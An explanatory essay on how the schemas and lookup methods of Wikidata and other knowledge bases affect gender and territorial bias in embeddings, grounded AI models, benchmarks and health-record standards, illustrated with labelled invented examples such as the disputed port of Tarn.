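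The two models nevertheless differed on which occupations were most male or most female. The table compares the top 80 occupations on each model's lists. Overlap is the number of occupations on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The last column gives the approximate overlap of two lists drawn at random, calculated from the number of occupations in each sample.

| Sample | Occupations | Overlap of male lists | Overlap of female lists | Overlap by chance |
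|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 100 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Arabian Peninsula | 200 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| India | 430 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| United States | 1,886 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Das and colleagues single out Kenya as a place where the models agree more, but any two lists of 80 drawn from the same 100 occupations must share at least 60. In most of these samples, the models agree little more than random lists would. At least one model must therefore be a poor guide to which occupations Wikidata links to men or women. A developer who read only the TransE ranking could correct the wrong occupations in a product that used ComplEx.

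The comparison between countries is harder to interpret, because Das and colleagues trained each model once on all the samples together, then ran the gender test separately on each country's people. As in Dana's example, ComplEx's score changes by the same amount for every person. If they applied the published formula, ComplEx must have given each occupation the same result in every country, and its lists differ only because some occupations are missing from some countries' data. That would explain why "sitarist" stood out for India and "Islamic jurist" for the Arabian Peninsula, results that Das and colleagues attribute to cultural heritage.

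### The Global North and South

Das and Soni (2025), in *Social Biases in Knowledge Representations of Wikidata*, avoided this problem by training separate models for 21 countries and regions. They hid half of the people's occupations, learned embeddings from the remaining statements, and had a classifier predict the hidden ones. They did this with four kinds of embedding: TransE, DistMult, CompGCN and GeKC.

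In this study, a "male-biased" occupation is one that the classifier recognises more reliably for men than for women, even if most people who do the job are women. The average gap depended on the embedding. With GeKC, the classifier recognised 90% of men's occupations and 81% of women's. With TransE the figures were 90% and 86%, and with CompGCN both were 85%.

For each country, Das and Soni counted the male-biased, female-biased and neutral occupations, then used software to group countries with similar counts. They report that, for all four kinds of embedding, the groups broadly match the division between the richer Global North and the poorer Global South. But with CompGCN, Brazil is in the northern group, and Israel, South Korea and New Zealand are in the southern one.

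Differences in how much Wikidata contains about each country could explain much of this pattern. Das and Soni describe adding up the counts without dividing them by a country's number of occupations, so a country with more occupations will tend to have higher counts of every kind. Twelve of the 21 places were also in the 2023 study. The eight with the most occupations in that study, from Brazil with 527 to the United States with 1,886, are all in CompGCN's northern group. The other four, which had between 200 and 430, are all in the southern group.

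Das and Soni also list occupations that are male-biased in the North and female-biased in the South, and the reverse. They interpret the lists as a contrast between intellectual and physical work. But physician and photographer appear on both lists for TransE, so it is hard to draw a neat contrast.

### ImageNet's labels for people

The schema had a more direct effect in ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled images used in many advances in computer vision. Its makers took their categories from WordNet, a database that groups English nouns by meaning and arranges them from broad to narrow. They searched the web for pictures of each noun and paid workers to confirm that the pictures matched. This method works for a category like "Burmese cat", but nobody can see from a photograph whether someone is a philanthropist, and workers who try must rely on their idea of what philanthropists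 look like.

In 2009 the makers of ImageNet removed categories that WordNet marked as offensive, but many others remained. Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairer Datasets*, reviewed all 2,832 categories of people and judged 1,593 of them unsafe. The unsafe categories contained 600,040 images, about half of all the images under "person". Of the remaining 1,239 categories, only 158 described something that a picture could show. Yang and colleagues planned to remove the unsafe categories from ImageNet and advised developers to train only on the 158.

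"Unsafe" covered both slurs and labels that may offend if misapplied, such as those for religion or sexual orientation. Excluding the second kind is a value judgment, since people can agree that a label is accurate and still disagree about whether software should guess it from a face. The reviewers were 12 graduate students in one department, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that offensiveness is subjective and changes over time.

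Most research with ImageNet used a subset of 1,000 categories, of which only scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player described people, so the problem affected fewer models than one might expect from the numbers. ImageNet is still a clear case of a schema effect, because better photographs could not have made a slur an acceptable label.

### What bias studies cover

Kraft and Usbeck reviewed 18 papers on social bias in knowledge graphs and traced how it can enter at each stage, from the people who contribute facts to the models that learn from those facts. Software that extracts facts from text also introduces errors. One widely used program made more mistakes with women's names than with men's, and another recognised marriages more reliably for men. Writers also tend to mention what they find unusual, which may help explain why Wikidata records ethnicity mainly for minorities.

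All the studies of embeddings in the survey treated gender as binary. Some also tested ethnicity, religion or nationality, and most looked at how these characteristics affected predictions of a person's occupation. Only one study compared a model's bias with the frequencies in the original data, and it found that training had exaggerated them. The two later studies by Das's group also included only men and women. Das and Soni say this is because Wikidata has extremely few non-binary people.

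Fisher and colleagues report no results for non-binary people because of how they designed their tests and because there were few entries. They attribute fixed gender labels to the structure of knowledge graphs, but Wikidata's schema already accepted several genders besides male and female in 2019, so it did not force anyone to limit the test to two. Their method could also have compared one gender with the average of all the others, an option they mention for nationality.

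### Schema, coverage or real inequality

Adding missing facts can reduce a coverage effect but not a schema effect. Even a complete knowledge base would still reflect real inequality, such as the fact that all US presidents have been men.

The best test of coverage kept the schema fixed and changed the data. In *Are knowledge graph embedding models biased*, Radstok, Chekol and Schäfer (2021) started with a small sample of Wikidata that researchers often use for training. The sample had 4,905 men and 717 women. They added 2,893 women from the full Wikidata, all from the sample's five most common occupations. They used TransE to find the 100 most likely people in each occupation, both before and after adding the women.

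| Occupation | Women in original sample | Women predicted | Women in enlarged sample | Women predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| politician | 13.4% | 20.0% | 33.9% | 47.0% |
| football player | 0.9% | 2.0% | 49.5% | 91.9% |
| physicist | 1.8% | 2.0% | 26.5% | 44.0% |

The original predictions were partly due to a gap in the sample, which left out women who were already in Wikidata. Radstok and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in the data, not the models. Their results only partly support this, because in every row the model predicted more women than the data contained, and by a wide margin after the change. The enlarged sample is also not more accurate in every respect. Because the aim was balance, women make up half of its football players, far more than in the sample it replaced.

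For most occupations, the available data cannot separate the causes of a gender imbalance. Wikidata had 24 male bankers for each female one in Fisher and colleagues' data. Banks employed few women in senior positions for most of their history, which would produce a real imbalance. Women who did become bankers may also be less likely than men to have an entry. To separate the two causes, researchers would need an independent list of bankers who meet Wikidata's standards for inclusion, and none of these studies had one.

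*Model-Agnostic Bias Measurement in Link Prediction* compares predictions from embeddings alone with those from systems that also use a language model, and finds that gender bias tends to be higher when a language model is used. The extra bias could come from the language model's training text, in which case editing the knowledge base would not remove it. *GKnow* (2026), a test for language models, separates gender that follows from a word's meaning, as with "woman", from gender that rests on a stereotype, as with "the nurturing person". In Fisher and colleagues' results, "nun" would belong to the first kind and "nurse" to the second.

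### Changing the schema but not the facts

Researchers could measure a schema's effect directly by training the same model on the same facts under two schemas and comparing its predictions about people. No experiment of this kind on social bias appears to have been published. *Relational Database Data Lineage Ontology* (2026) compares predictions under two ontologies, but it is about how parts of databases derive from one another.

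*Comparison of Metadata Representation Models for Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Egami, Matsushita and colleagues, 2025) compares three formats for storing the same Wikidata statements and their qualifiers. The embedding model TransE scored 0.53 and 0.46 with two of the formats but only 0.18 with the third, on a scale where 1 means that the model always ranks the right answer first. The third format creates a separate copy of the relation for each statement, so the model had to learn 29,158 relations, most of which appeared only once, compared with 138 in the best format. On a second dataset, about the plots of mystery stories, the formats did about equally well. All three formats kept the same categories, so the experiment shows the effect of storage, not of categorizing the world differently.

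Iana and Paulheim (2020), in *More is not Always Better*, used rules to add statements to DBpedia that follow from those already in it. For example, if a knowledge base states that A is part of B and B is part of C, a rule can add that A is part of C. These additions increased DBpedia's size by only 1% to 1.5%. Iana and Paulheim then used embeddings to sort cities, films and other items into classes. The original data gave the best result in 19 of 20 comparisons.

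The model learned from random paths through the graph, and statements about location made up a much larger share of those paths after the change. The additions did help with one task, judging the similarity of documents. A small change in the rules can therefore alter what a model learns without adding any independent information. It is unknown whether such a change can also alter what the model associates with men, women or ethnic groups.

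The subclass link between "transgender female" and "female", which Wikidata's editors removed for two years, would suit such an experiment. TransE would give the two values separate embeddings and treat the link as one more statement to learn from. Researchers could train one model with the link and one without it, then compare the occupations that each predicts for trans women such as the invented novelist Bea. They would need to train each version many times, because the embeddings start out random and Wikidata has so few trans women that a difference between two single runs could easily be due to chance.

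## Models that look facts up before answering

A model trained on a knowledge base keeps the categories it has learned until someone retrains it. Developers can instead use grounding, in which the model consults an outside source for each question and bases its answer on what it finds. This helps with disputed facts because the model can retrieve a statement together with its dates, its references and the name of whoever disputes it. The user sees these details only if the model looks them up and includes them in its answer.

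### From a question to a sentence

Suppose a user asks a chatbot which country Tarn is in. Tarn is the invented port that Norland governs and Estmark claims. Editors have entered both countries, with dates and disputants, and marked Estmark as preferred. The system needs four steps to answer.

The model first has to identify the right item. Tarn is also the name of a river and a department in France, so a search returns several candidates, and it has to pick out the port. Picking the river would be an ordinary error. The choice matters more when a disputed place has several items of its own. A search for Jerusalem may lead to an item for the whole city or one for East Jerusalem, and the two may have different values for country.

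The model then chooses a property. In a question about which country a place is in, "in" could refer to the government in control or to the state with the better legal claim. The model has to guess which one the user meant, unless the knowledge base's designers have removed that choice by providing only a single "country" property. Similarly, "nationality" can lead to either citizenship or ethnic group in Wikidata, so a question about a Basque novelist's nationality could get the answer "Spain" or "Basques".

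Next the model runs a query. If it queries only the truthy statements, it receives the single word "Estmark", without Norland's rival claim or any qualifiers.

Finally, the model turns the result into a sentence, most obviously "Tarn is in Estmark." This presents the editors' preferred value as plain fact, like the one line in Google's fact box. The model may add from memory that Norland governs the port. This is more likely for famous disputes because, as *Wikidata Search Traces* (Chenene, Rosas-Hinostroza and colleagues, 2026) points out, models' memory is least reliable for less prominent subjects. A user who asks about Crimea will probably hear of the dispute, but one who asks about a reef in the South China Sea may not.

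### The Wikidata Embedding Project

Wikimedia Deutschland's *Toward Reliable Generative AIs* (2025) announced the launch of the Wikidata Embedding Project on 1 October 2025. Wikimedia Deutschland, the German association that maintains Wikidata's software, wanted to give developers an open alternative to large technology companies' products. The project turns Wikidata's items into text, then into embeddings. These embeddings help a model find the right item when the user's words do not match its name, whereas others predict missing facts.

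Wikidata's *Vector Database* gives an example of the text that is embedded for an item, the novelist Douglas Adams. The text starts with his name, a short description and his alternative names, followed by statements such as "instance of: human" and "sex or gender: male". The embedding therefore also represents the ambiguous label "sex or gender". If an item has too many statements for one embedding, the software splits them into several parts. Each part repeats the name, the description and the class, while every other statement goes into only one part. If an editor classifies a group as a terrorist organisation, that class therefore affects all of the group's embeddings, whereas a note that someone disputes one of its other statements affects only one.

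Developers can also restrict a search to items of a given class. A search for terrorist organisations will then leave out an armed group that editors have classed as a political party, even if its description matches the query.

The search combines the embeddings with a keyword search. Each item's score is the sum of 1/(60 + rank) over the lists in which it appears. If the port of Tarn comes first in the embedding search and third in the keyword search, it scores 1/61 + 1/63 = 0.0323. If the French department comes fourth in the embedding search and first in the keyword search, it scores 1/64 + 1/61 = 0.0320. The port ranks higher by such a small margin that a different class in an item's text could change which item the model picks.

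Only items with at least one Wikipedia article have embeddings. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add Wikidata Vector Database to WMF infrastructure for easy access* puts their number at about 23 million, out of roughly 119 million Wikidata entries at launch. People without a Wikipedia article are therefore harder to find this way, because of a gap in coverage rather than a limit of the schema. The embeddings also come from snapshots. The first version used data from September 2024, when Ahmed al-Sharaa was still a rebel leader, and a version using May 2026 data followed in July 2026. A model can fetch current statements once it has found an item, so an old snapshot mainly affects which items it finds. Wikidata warns that the search results are starting points for further investigation, not direct answers.

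### What the lookups return

A model can also run its own lookups in Wikidata through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from the AI company Anthropic for connecting models to outside tools. Wikidata's *MCP* describes tools that search for items and properties, list an item's statements, give the details of one property, trace an item's classes and run queries. Judging by these descriptions, a model that looked up Tarn's country should receive the following.

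| Lookup | Result for Tarn |
|---|---|
| Overview of the item's statements | Norland; Estmark |
| Details of the "country" property | both countries, with dates, disputants and references |
| Query over truthy statements | Estmark |

The overview leaves out qualifiers and references. A model that uses only the overview could write that Tarn is in Norland and Estmark, as though the border ran through the harbour. Listing two countries at least hints that something is unusual, but that hint would be missing if the editors had entered only Estmark, with a qualifier noting that Norland disputes it. Wikidata recommends the detailed lookup when the context of a claim matters, but the overview may give a model no sign that it does.

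PyPI's *Wikidata MCP*, apparently an older description of the same tools, still includes qualifiers in the overview. Leaving them out shortens the result, which is probably why the developers did it. But it also means a programmer can hide a dispute from models without anyone changing the schema or the data.

The query tool returns only ten rows by default, so a model that queries it for the governments that recognise Kosovo may get ten names and treat them as the full list.

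The Wikidata page recommends to programmers a plugin with the slogan "SPARQL = no hallucination". A query in SPARQL, Wikidata's query language, returns only what the database contains, but the model still has to write the query. Wikimedia's *Wikidata MCP*, the summary of a conference session, acknowledges that many models can write valid queries without properly understanding Wikidata's data model. For instance, a model that searches for women novelists using only the value "female" will miss Bea, the invented novelist whose value is "trans woman", even though the query runs without an error and every name it returns is correct.

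### Search agents and the unique answer

To train models to explore Wikidata over many lookups, Chenene and colleagues built questions from a frozen copy from February 2026, with about 48 million items and 262 million facts. Each question is built around an item the model must identify, such as a Formula One race. Software describes the race by its circuit and season, then replaces those names with further clues. "Circuit de Monaco" becomes a street circuit for motor racing, and the 1986 season becomes a season that included a certain Belgian race. After ten such steps, the final question is how many laps the race had, and the answer is 78.

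These questions must pass two checks. Only one item in the database may fit all the clues, and removing any of the newly added clues must make at least one other item fit. A model then solved the questions with hints, and the team published 10,235 records of successful searches as training data. Of these, 9,563 are for simpler questions that name an item and ask for one fact about it.

To test the search environment, the team gave two models 100 questions without hints. Each model used the same 13 lookup functions in two setups. In one, it called the functions directly and received every result in its conversation. In the other, it wrote code that could run many lookups and keep the results out of the conversation.

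| Correct answers out of 50 | Direct calls | Through code |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna, simple questions | 40 | 42 |
| gpt-6-luna, multi-step questions | 9 | 19 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, simple questions | 40 | 46 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, multi-step questions | 20 | 28 |

Overall, using code instead of direct calls raised the number of correct answers from 49 to 61 for gpt-6-luna and from 60 to 74 for Qwen3.8-27B, a model that anyone can download. Code mainly helped the models search further. On the multi-step questions, gpt-6-luna averaged 15,575 lookups with code and 13 with direct calls. Once a model reached the right item, it answered correctly about equally often with either method. The experiment compares two ways of looking facts up, so it doesn't show how much better the models did than they would have from memory.

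When a fact is disputed, the rule that only one item may fit can reject a neutral question and accept questions that take a side. Suppose that Estmark is a monarchy and Norland a republic. A question that only asks which country Tarn is in has two valid answers, so it fails the check. "Which monarchy is Tarn in?" passes because only Estmark fits, and "Which republic is Tarn in?" passes because only Norland does. The data supports both questions, but each presupposes something the other side denies. Tarn's country can also serve as a clue, as in a question about a port in Estmark with 80,000 inhabitants. The check only counts the items that fit a clue and doesn't test whether the clue is disputed.

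The team kept for training only the searches whose final answer matched the expected one. If a model had replied that Norland governs Tarn and Estmark claims it, the filter would probably have discarded that search. It removed 552 of 1,224 multi-step searches and 1,567 of 11,130 simple ones. Most were presumably real failures, but the totals don't show whether some were reasonable objections to the question.

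Chenene and colleagues acknowledge that their data contain no questions with several valid answers or with none. They even tell models that every question has an answer and to continue until they find it, which would be bad advice for a question about the citizenship of a stateless person. They suggest adding questions that several items fit, or none, and rewarding models for listing all the answers or reporting that there are none. This would help with Tarn, where editors have entered two countries, but not where editors have entered one country and recorded the dispute in a qualifier, since only one item would fit the question.

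Their lookup for statements returns qualifiers, but by default it leaves out normal values if there are preferred ones. For Tarn, a model would receive Estmark, with a note that Norland disputes it. The lookup would leave out the fact that Norland has governed the port since 1996 unless the model changed the default.

### Disputed places in a test of knowledge

Researchers also use knowledge bases to check models' answers. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) compiled 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity to estimate the size of models whose makers keep it secret. The idea is that a model needs space to store facts it cannot work out, so one that knows more obscure facts is probably larger. The models answer from memory, but the correct answers to 557 of the questions come from Wikidata, so its editors' choice of value determines whether a model gets a point on those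 questions.

After a first round of testing, Li checked the harder questions from Wikidata against other sources. (Li reports 557 of these questions, but that is the total for all seven difficulty levels, and the three hardest have 341.) Most of the problems were errors or ambiguities. Wikidata still listed the streaming company Roku in Los Gatos, although it had moved to San Jose in 2019, and the question "In what year was Putnam founded?" did not specify which Putnam.

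On other questions, Wikidata gave one answer where a model could reasonably give another. It listed Loaita Cay, in the Spratly Islands, under Vietnam, although China and the Philippines also claim it. It listed Cape Plaka, in Crimea, under Ukraine. More research would not have produced a single correct answer for the cay, because the relevant fact is that all three countries claim it.

Li's policy was either to drop such questions or to accept Wikidata's choice as the correct answer. Li dropped the question about Loaita Cay. Li doesn't specify what happened to the one about Cape Plaka, but the policy implies that it stayed, with "Ukraine" as the correct answer. That is a defensible position, and most governments hold it, but a model that answers "Russia" on the basis of who controls the cape scores the same as one that has no information about the cape. Another AI model marked the answers,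 and for questions like this it could choose only "correct", "wrong" or "refusal", with no separate verdict for an answer that describes the dispute.

Li was more flexible about founders. The Cinémathèque de Tanger, a cinema in Morocco, has three, and the marking model was to accept any of them. It could also have accepted any claimant to a disputed place, or required answers to name the dispute. The best rule depends on whether the test should measure knowledge of law, control or the disagreement, so choosing one is a value judgment.

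Other rules in the test can settle disputes without anyone noticing. Where Wikidata had several founding dates for a museum, Li took the one with the most references. Applied to Tarn, that rule would favour whichever country's supporters had added more references. Li also removed about 15% of the candidate questions because a smaller model had answered them correctly and a larger one had not. If the larger model answered differently from Wikidata because it knew about a dispute, the question would be removed with no record of why.

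The effect on scores is tiny because each question counts for about 0.07 percentage points of a model's overall result and Li names only three contested places. The third is Mount Ashley, which Wikidata put in the United Kingdom although it is in South Georgia, a separate British territory. The effect would be larger on a test made up entirely of border questions.

Wikidata's errors had more influence than its disputes. Only a quarter of the company headquarters that Li checked were right, compared with about 95% of founding years and all the river mouths. When Li corrected a handful of wrong answers, the questions dropped two levels from the hardest, because models had been losing points for correct answers that contradicted Wikidata.

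### Disputed territories in 49 languages

Research on border questions began with BorderLines, a set of 720 multiple-choice questions about 251 disputed territories. Each question appears in the languages of the countries that claim the territory. In tests with these questions, models often gave different answers depending on the language, so people from two neighbouring countries could ask the same chatbot about an island and each be told that it belonged to their own country.

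In *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (2024), Li, Luo and colleagues, a team led by a different Li, tested whether looking facts up would help. Their dataset, BordIRlines, adds 7,436 passages from 905 Wikipedia articles in 49 languages. For each question, a search system picked the ten most relevant passages and gave them to the model to use in its answer. One version used only passages in the language of the question. Another also used passages in English and the languages of the other claimants. For Ceuta, a Spanish city claimed by Morocco, the languages were Spanish, Arabic and English.

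The team measured how often a model gave the same answer to the same question in different languages. For Command-R, a model trained to work with retrieved text, consistency rose from 64.2 without passages to 74.3 with passages in the language of the question and 78.7 with passages in several languages. For GPT-4o, passages in the language of the question lowered consistency from 79.9 to 77.2. With those passages, an Arabic speaker and a Spanish speaker got answers based on different articles, which may explain the drop.

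A second score measures how much an answer depends on whether the question is in the language of the country in control or that of another claimant. For Command-R, this bias fell from 28.7 without passages to 12.2 with passages in the language of the question and 5.9 with passages in several languages. For GPT-4o-mini, it fell from 23.6 without passages to 0.9 with passages in several languages.

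A model that assigned every disputed island to China in all 49 languages would score perfectly for consistency, but its answers would not necessarily be fair. The study's third measure, factuality, improved for all four models in the main experiment when they had passages to consult. But the team measured factuality by comparing the model's answer in English with the claimant in the dataset's own knowledge base. As in Li's test of obscure facts, someone had decided in advance which claimant was the right answer. Li and colleagues also found that, even with good passages, models sometimes interpreted the same text selectively to fit the view they already gave.

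The results are limited evidence about schemas, because the models read paragraphs rather than statements. A paragraph about Ceuta can explain in one sentence that Spain governs the city and that Morocco claims it. The experiment shows that models give steadier answers when their source contains several perspectives. It did not test what happens when a field has room for only one value, or when a qualifier records the second perspective and the lookup drops it.

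Researchers could test that by giving a model the truthy value for each of the same 251 territories in one run and the full statements in another, then counting how many answers in each run mention the dispute. If the full statements made no difference, the problem would lie in how the model words its answers, not in the lookup. The study by Chenene and colleagues doesn't settle this either, since it scored only whether the final answer was correct.

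### Does a lookup make an answer objective?

Kraft and Soulier argue in *Knowledge-Enhanced Language Models Are Not Bias-Proof* (2024) that grounding a language model in a knowledge base can make partial knowledge look neutral. They say AI engineers tend to treat knowledge as independent of who holds it. Researchers usually discuss bias as a flaw of language models and their training text, then propose knowledge bases to correct the models' mistakes, which suggests that the knowledge bases have no bias of their own. One Google team, for example, called knowledge graphs "factual in nature" because of their trusted sources and human editors.

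Kraft and Soulier draw on feminist philosophers who hold that what people can know depends partly on their place in society. In a 2023 survey, 13% of active editors on Wikimedia's projects were women and 4% were gender-diverse. In 2018, more than half of the editors lived in Western Europe. Some editors who are women or LGBTQIA+ have faced harassment and death threats, and women's edits are more likely to be undone. If the people a category describes have left or never joined, the remaining editors will define it without them. A model that then repeats their definition as fact gives it more authority than it deserves.

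One of their historical examples is the philosopher Alison Adam's criticism of Cyc, an early knowledge base of common sense. She objected that Cyc could not represent contradictory information and so contained only one view of the world. Wikidata's schema accepts contradictory values, so the criticism does not apply to its full statements, but it does apply when a model looks up only the truthy ones.

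To test whether Wikidata reduces bias, Kraft and Soulier compared the language model RoBERTa with KEPLER and CoLAKE, two existing versions of it trained on Wikidata's facts. One test measured how often each model chose the stereotypical sentence from a pair, with 50% as the ideal. Another had each model complete facts about people, such as a place of birth.

| | RoBERTa | KEPLER | CoLAKE |
|---|---|---|---|
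| Prefers the stereotype | 58.7% | 58.2% | 58.5% |
| Correct facts about women | 12.7% | 13.1% | 13.8% |
| Correct facts about men | 19.4% | 18.8% | 21.0% |

Training on Wikidata left the preference for stereotypes almost unchanged. KEPLER narrowed the gap between women and men slightly, and CoLAKE widened it. On a third test, which measures associations between groups and attributes, KEPLER did worse than RoBERTa on average and CoLAKE did better.

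These results are evidence against the idea that adding knowledge removes bias, but they have limited bearing on grounding because the models learned Wikidata's facts during training rather than looking them up. Kraft and Soulier leave models that do look facts up to future research. They also measured the models' output but not how people received it. Their central claim, that the word "knowledge" makes a partial view seem objective, is based on how engineers write about their work. An experiment could test this claim by showing readers the same sentence with and without a link to Wikidata and asking how disputed they think the matter is.

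Wikimedia Deutschland's announcement uses the kind of language that Kraft and Soulier have in mind. The organization promises that models can draw on "verified data", although Wikidata accepts statements without references. It also calls the project equitable because a diverse community of volunteers can add neglected topics and perspectives. That may be true, but the editor surveys show how uneven the community still is.

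There is still a good case for grounding, even if much of this is true. The alternative to a partial knowledge base is usually a model's memory, which comes from text with its own biases. BordIRlines offers evidence that consulting a source makes models agree more with the record and depend less on the user's language, even when the source is open to dispute. Wikidata adds that language models favour whatever their training text repeats most, whereas a knowledge base stores each statement once. A small country's claim to an island can therefore have the same standing as a large country's, provided that an editor has entered both and the lookup returns both.

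Models' answers are also easier to correct when the models look facts up. When Wikidata's editors update the location of Roku's headquarters, every model that consults the entry can give the new answer the same day, whereas correcting a model's memory generally requires more training. Until the editors update the entry, however, all those models may repeat the old location, including some that would have answered correctly from memory.

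The best argument for grounding is that it lets readers check an answer. A model that answers from memory that Tarn is in Estmark cannot show its source, but a grounded model can link to the entry, which lists both countries, their ranks and the names of the disputants. It can also pass on the references, if they exist and it makes the detailed lookup. Adding only "according to Wikidata" is less useful, because the answer sounds well sourced but readers who don't look up the entry won't learn that Norland disagrees.

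## Ways to record disagreement

The best test of a technique for recording disagreement is what a program gets back when it asks for a single value, as programs usually do. Ranks and "disputed by" qualifiers can fail this test, since a truthy query for the port of Tarn returns only Estmark. Dated designations do better, because "listed by the UN" still includes the source after a query has dropped the dates. Hospitals, historians and museums have developed other techniques, many of them for recording sex and gender.

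### Separate fields for sex and gender

The OMOP Common Data Model is a standard set of tables that lets medical researchers run the same study on records from many hospitals. Its table of persons has a column named "gender" meant for patients' sex. In *Can we migrate from "gender" to "sex" please?*, a discussion on the model's community forum, one participant proposed a gradual change. A "sex" column would first appear beside the old one, with values for men, women and intersex people. Once software had switched to it, a later version would drop the "gender" column. Gender would be recorded as a dated observation, which can change during a patient's life.

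Another participant replied that only the column's name was wrong, since it already held biological sex, gender could be recorded among the observations, and researchers could run any study they wanted. This assumes that hospitals fill in the column consistently, which others doubted. Front-desk staff enter most of the values, some come from old paper charts, and there is no value for intersex patients. A programmer converting a hospital's data will tend to copy a field called "gender" into a column called "gender", whatever the hospital's staff meant by it.

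The confusion can affect automatic checks. A trans man may need a smear test for cervical cancer, but software that treats "male" as a fact about anatomy will flag the test as an error. Renaming the column, though, would break almost every study package and tool that uses the model, and keeping the old and new columns for a few years would mean filling in and synchronising both. One programmer complained that small and medium-sized institutions already lack the resources to keep up with changes.

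HL7, an organisation that writes standards for exchanging health records, has five fields rather than two in its Gender Harmony model. The table applies them to Kim, an invented trans man who has taken testosterone for ten years.

| Element | What it holds | Kim's record |
|---|---|---|
| Gender identity | the patient's own answer | man |
| Recorded sex or gender | the entry in a document or older system | female (birth certificate); male (driving licence) |
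| Sex parameter for clinical use | which reference values suit a procedure | male for a hormone-related blood test; female for a pelvic scan |
| Name to use | what staff should call the patient | Kim |
| Pronouns | how staff should refer to the patient | he/him |

The sex parameter for clinical use exists because much medical equipment and software relies on expected values that differ by sex. Laboratories may use different formulas for men and women to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood, and some scanners require the operator to choose M or F. The parameter can differ between procedures and can link to the evidence behind it, such as a hormone test.

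A program that requests one of the five elements by name gets a value with a clear meaning. But a scanner that accepts only M or F still gets a single letter, and HL7 leaves each hospital to write the rules for reducing several values to one. According to HL7's published guide, the new elements are extensions in FHIR, one of HL7's exchange standards. Older software that reads only FHIR's original gender field will therefore miss them.

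The model also makes more work for the people who enter the data. A recorded sex or gender can have eight parts, including the issuer, the date and the name of the original field, but only the value is required. A clerk who fills in only the value will enter "female" without a source, which is no clearer than the old field.

SNOMED International's *Proposed reorganization of “Sex” in SNOMED CT*, a draft for discussion, would give SNOMED CT, a vocabulary of clinical terms, a set of context-free terms for sex that could be used as values in several fields of a patient's record. The field would then have to show whether "female" came from a birth certificate or a hormone test. This would avoid a separate term for every situation, but a program that extracted the term without its field would lose the distinction.

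### The Sullivan Review and sex at birth

People who agree on separate fields can still disagree about what each should record. The sociologist Alice Sullivan led a review for the UK government, published in March 2025, that favours recording sex separately from gender identity. It recommends that public bodies collect data on sex by default and ask for sex at birth, even from people who have changed their legal sex. One reason is to keep data comparable, since a definition based on legal sex would vary between countries and could change with the law.

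HL7 treats sex at birth as only one kind of recorded sex. It warns that sex at birth may not reflect an adult's current clinical condition, and that a hospital's record of it may not match the birth certificate. A statistician who follows men's and women's pay over fifty years needs a stable definition. A laboratory that applied the same definition to Kim's blood test might compare his results with the wrong range. Choosing the definition a field should use is therefore a value judgment.

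Under the Sullivan Review's approach, a query for Kim's sex returns "female". That answer has a clear meaning, but it doesn't show that Kim identifies as a man or that his driving licence lists him as male. A program has to query gender identity as well, which works only if somebody collected it.

### US health records after Executive Order 14168

Four of HL7's five elements nearly became a requirement for certified health-record software in the United States. In December 2023 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, added these four (gender identity, the sex parameter for clinical use, pronouns and name to use) and sexual orientation to what such software must be able to record about patients. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2023) gave the aim as supporting "a more inclusive health care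 system". Sexual orientation and gender identity were also in the third version of the national list of data for exchange between systems, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024).

On 20 January 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14168, which directed federal agencies to revise or remove policies and materials that conflicted with the order's position on biological sex. Two months later ONC suspended enforcement of the requirements on gender identity, sexual orientation and expanded data about sex, as Drummond Group's *What ONC’s 2025 Enforcement Discretion Means for Health IT Developers* explains. The suspension was to last twelve months or until a new regulation, whichever came first, according to Health IT Answers' *Executive Action and CEHRT Requirements*.

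In December 2025, ONC proposed deleting all five additions from the regulation, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. AHIMA (2025), an association of health information professionals, reports that a new version of the national data list would remove or change the entries for sex, sexual orientation and gender identity to comply with the order.

ONC released the final rule on 26 October 2026. According to Vaidya's *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026), it removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revises seven. The proposal would have removed 34. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* had listed the patient demographics criterion for revision, but the table of contents of the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), has no heading for it, which suggests that ONC did not revise it in this rule. Even so, developers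 have had little regulatory reason to add the fields since March 2025.

Certification is voluntary, and none of these steps stops a hospital from recording gender identity. But information can be lost when records move between systems. Suppose Kim's clinic records all five of HL7's elements and refers him to a hospital whose software has a field only for sex. The clinic can explain the rest in a letter, but a query on the hospital's database will return only the value in that field.

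### Recording how something is known

Historians can rarely ask people about their gender, so they have to rely on documents that may contradict each other. In *Modelling Gender Diversity*, Viktor Illmer and three colleagues propose adding a qualifier to each statement about gender to show how the information came about. They use four:

- Self-identified: the person stated it.
- Lived: the person lived in that gender from day to day.
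- Recorded: an institution or a piece of writing listed it.
- Assumed: someone inferred it from weak evidence, such as a title, pronoun or occupation.

One example is Murray Hall, a nineteenth-century US politician. Hall lived as a man and registered under a male name when he immigrated. When he died in 1901, officials had his body examined and registered him as female, and newspapers ridiculed him. The proposed entry for Hall has three statements.

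| Gender | How it is known | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| male | lived | normal |
| male | self-identified | normal |
| female | recorded | deprecated |

A detailed query returns all three rows. The simple query returns only "male", as the project's slides for *Modelling Gender Diversity* show. The historian's choice of ranks has settled the dispute in a way that respects how Hall presented himself, but the simple result hides the conflict between his life and the official record.

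Deprecating the third statement is also questionable under Wikidata's rules, which reserve the deprecated rank for statements known to be wrong. Officials did record Hall as female, so a statement that they did is true. Giving the two "male" statements preferred rank would produce the same simple answer without marking an accurate statement as an error. The proposal recommends preferring self-identified gender over recorded or assumed gender, although none of its examples uses the preferred rank.

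The simple query returns both "female" and "agender" for the Public Universal Friend, an American preacher who publicly identified as genderless from 1776, because both statements have normal rank. Earlier records listed the Friend as female. The result shows the disagreement but not the dates, so a user cannot tell that one value replaced the other.

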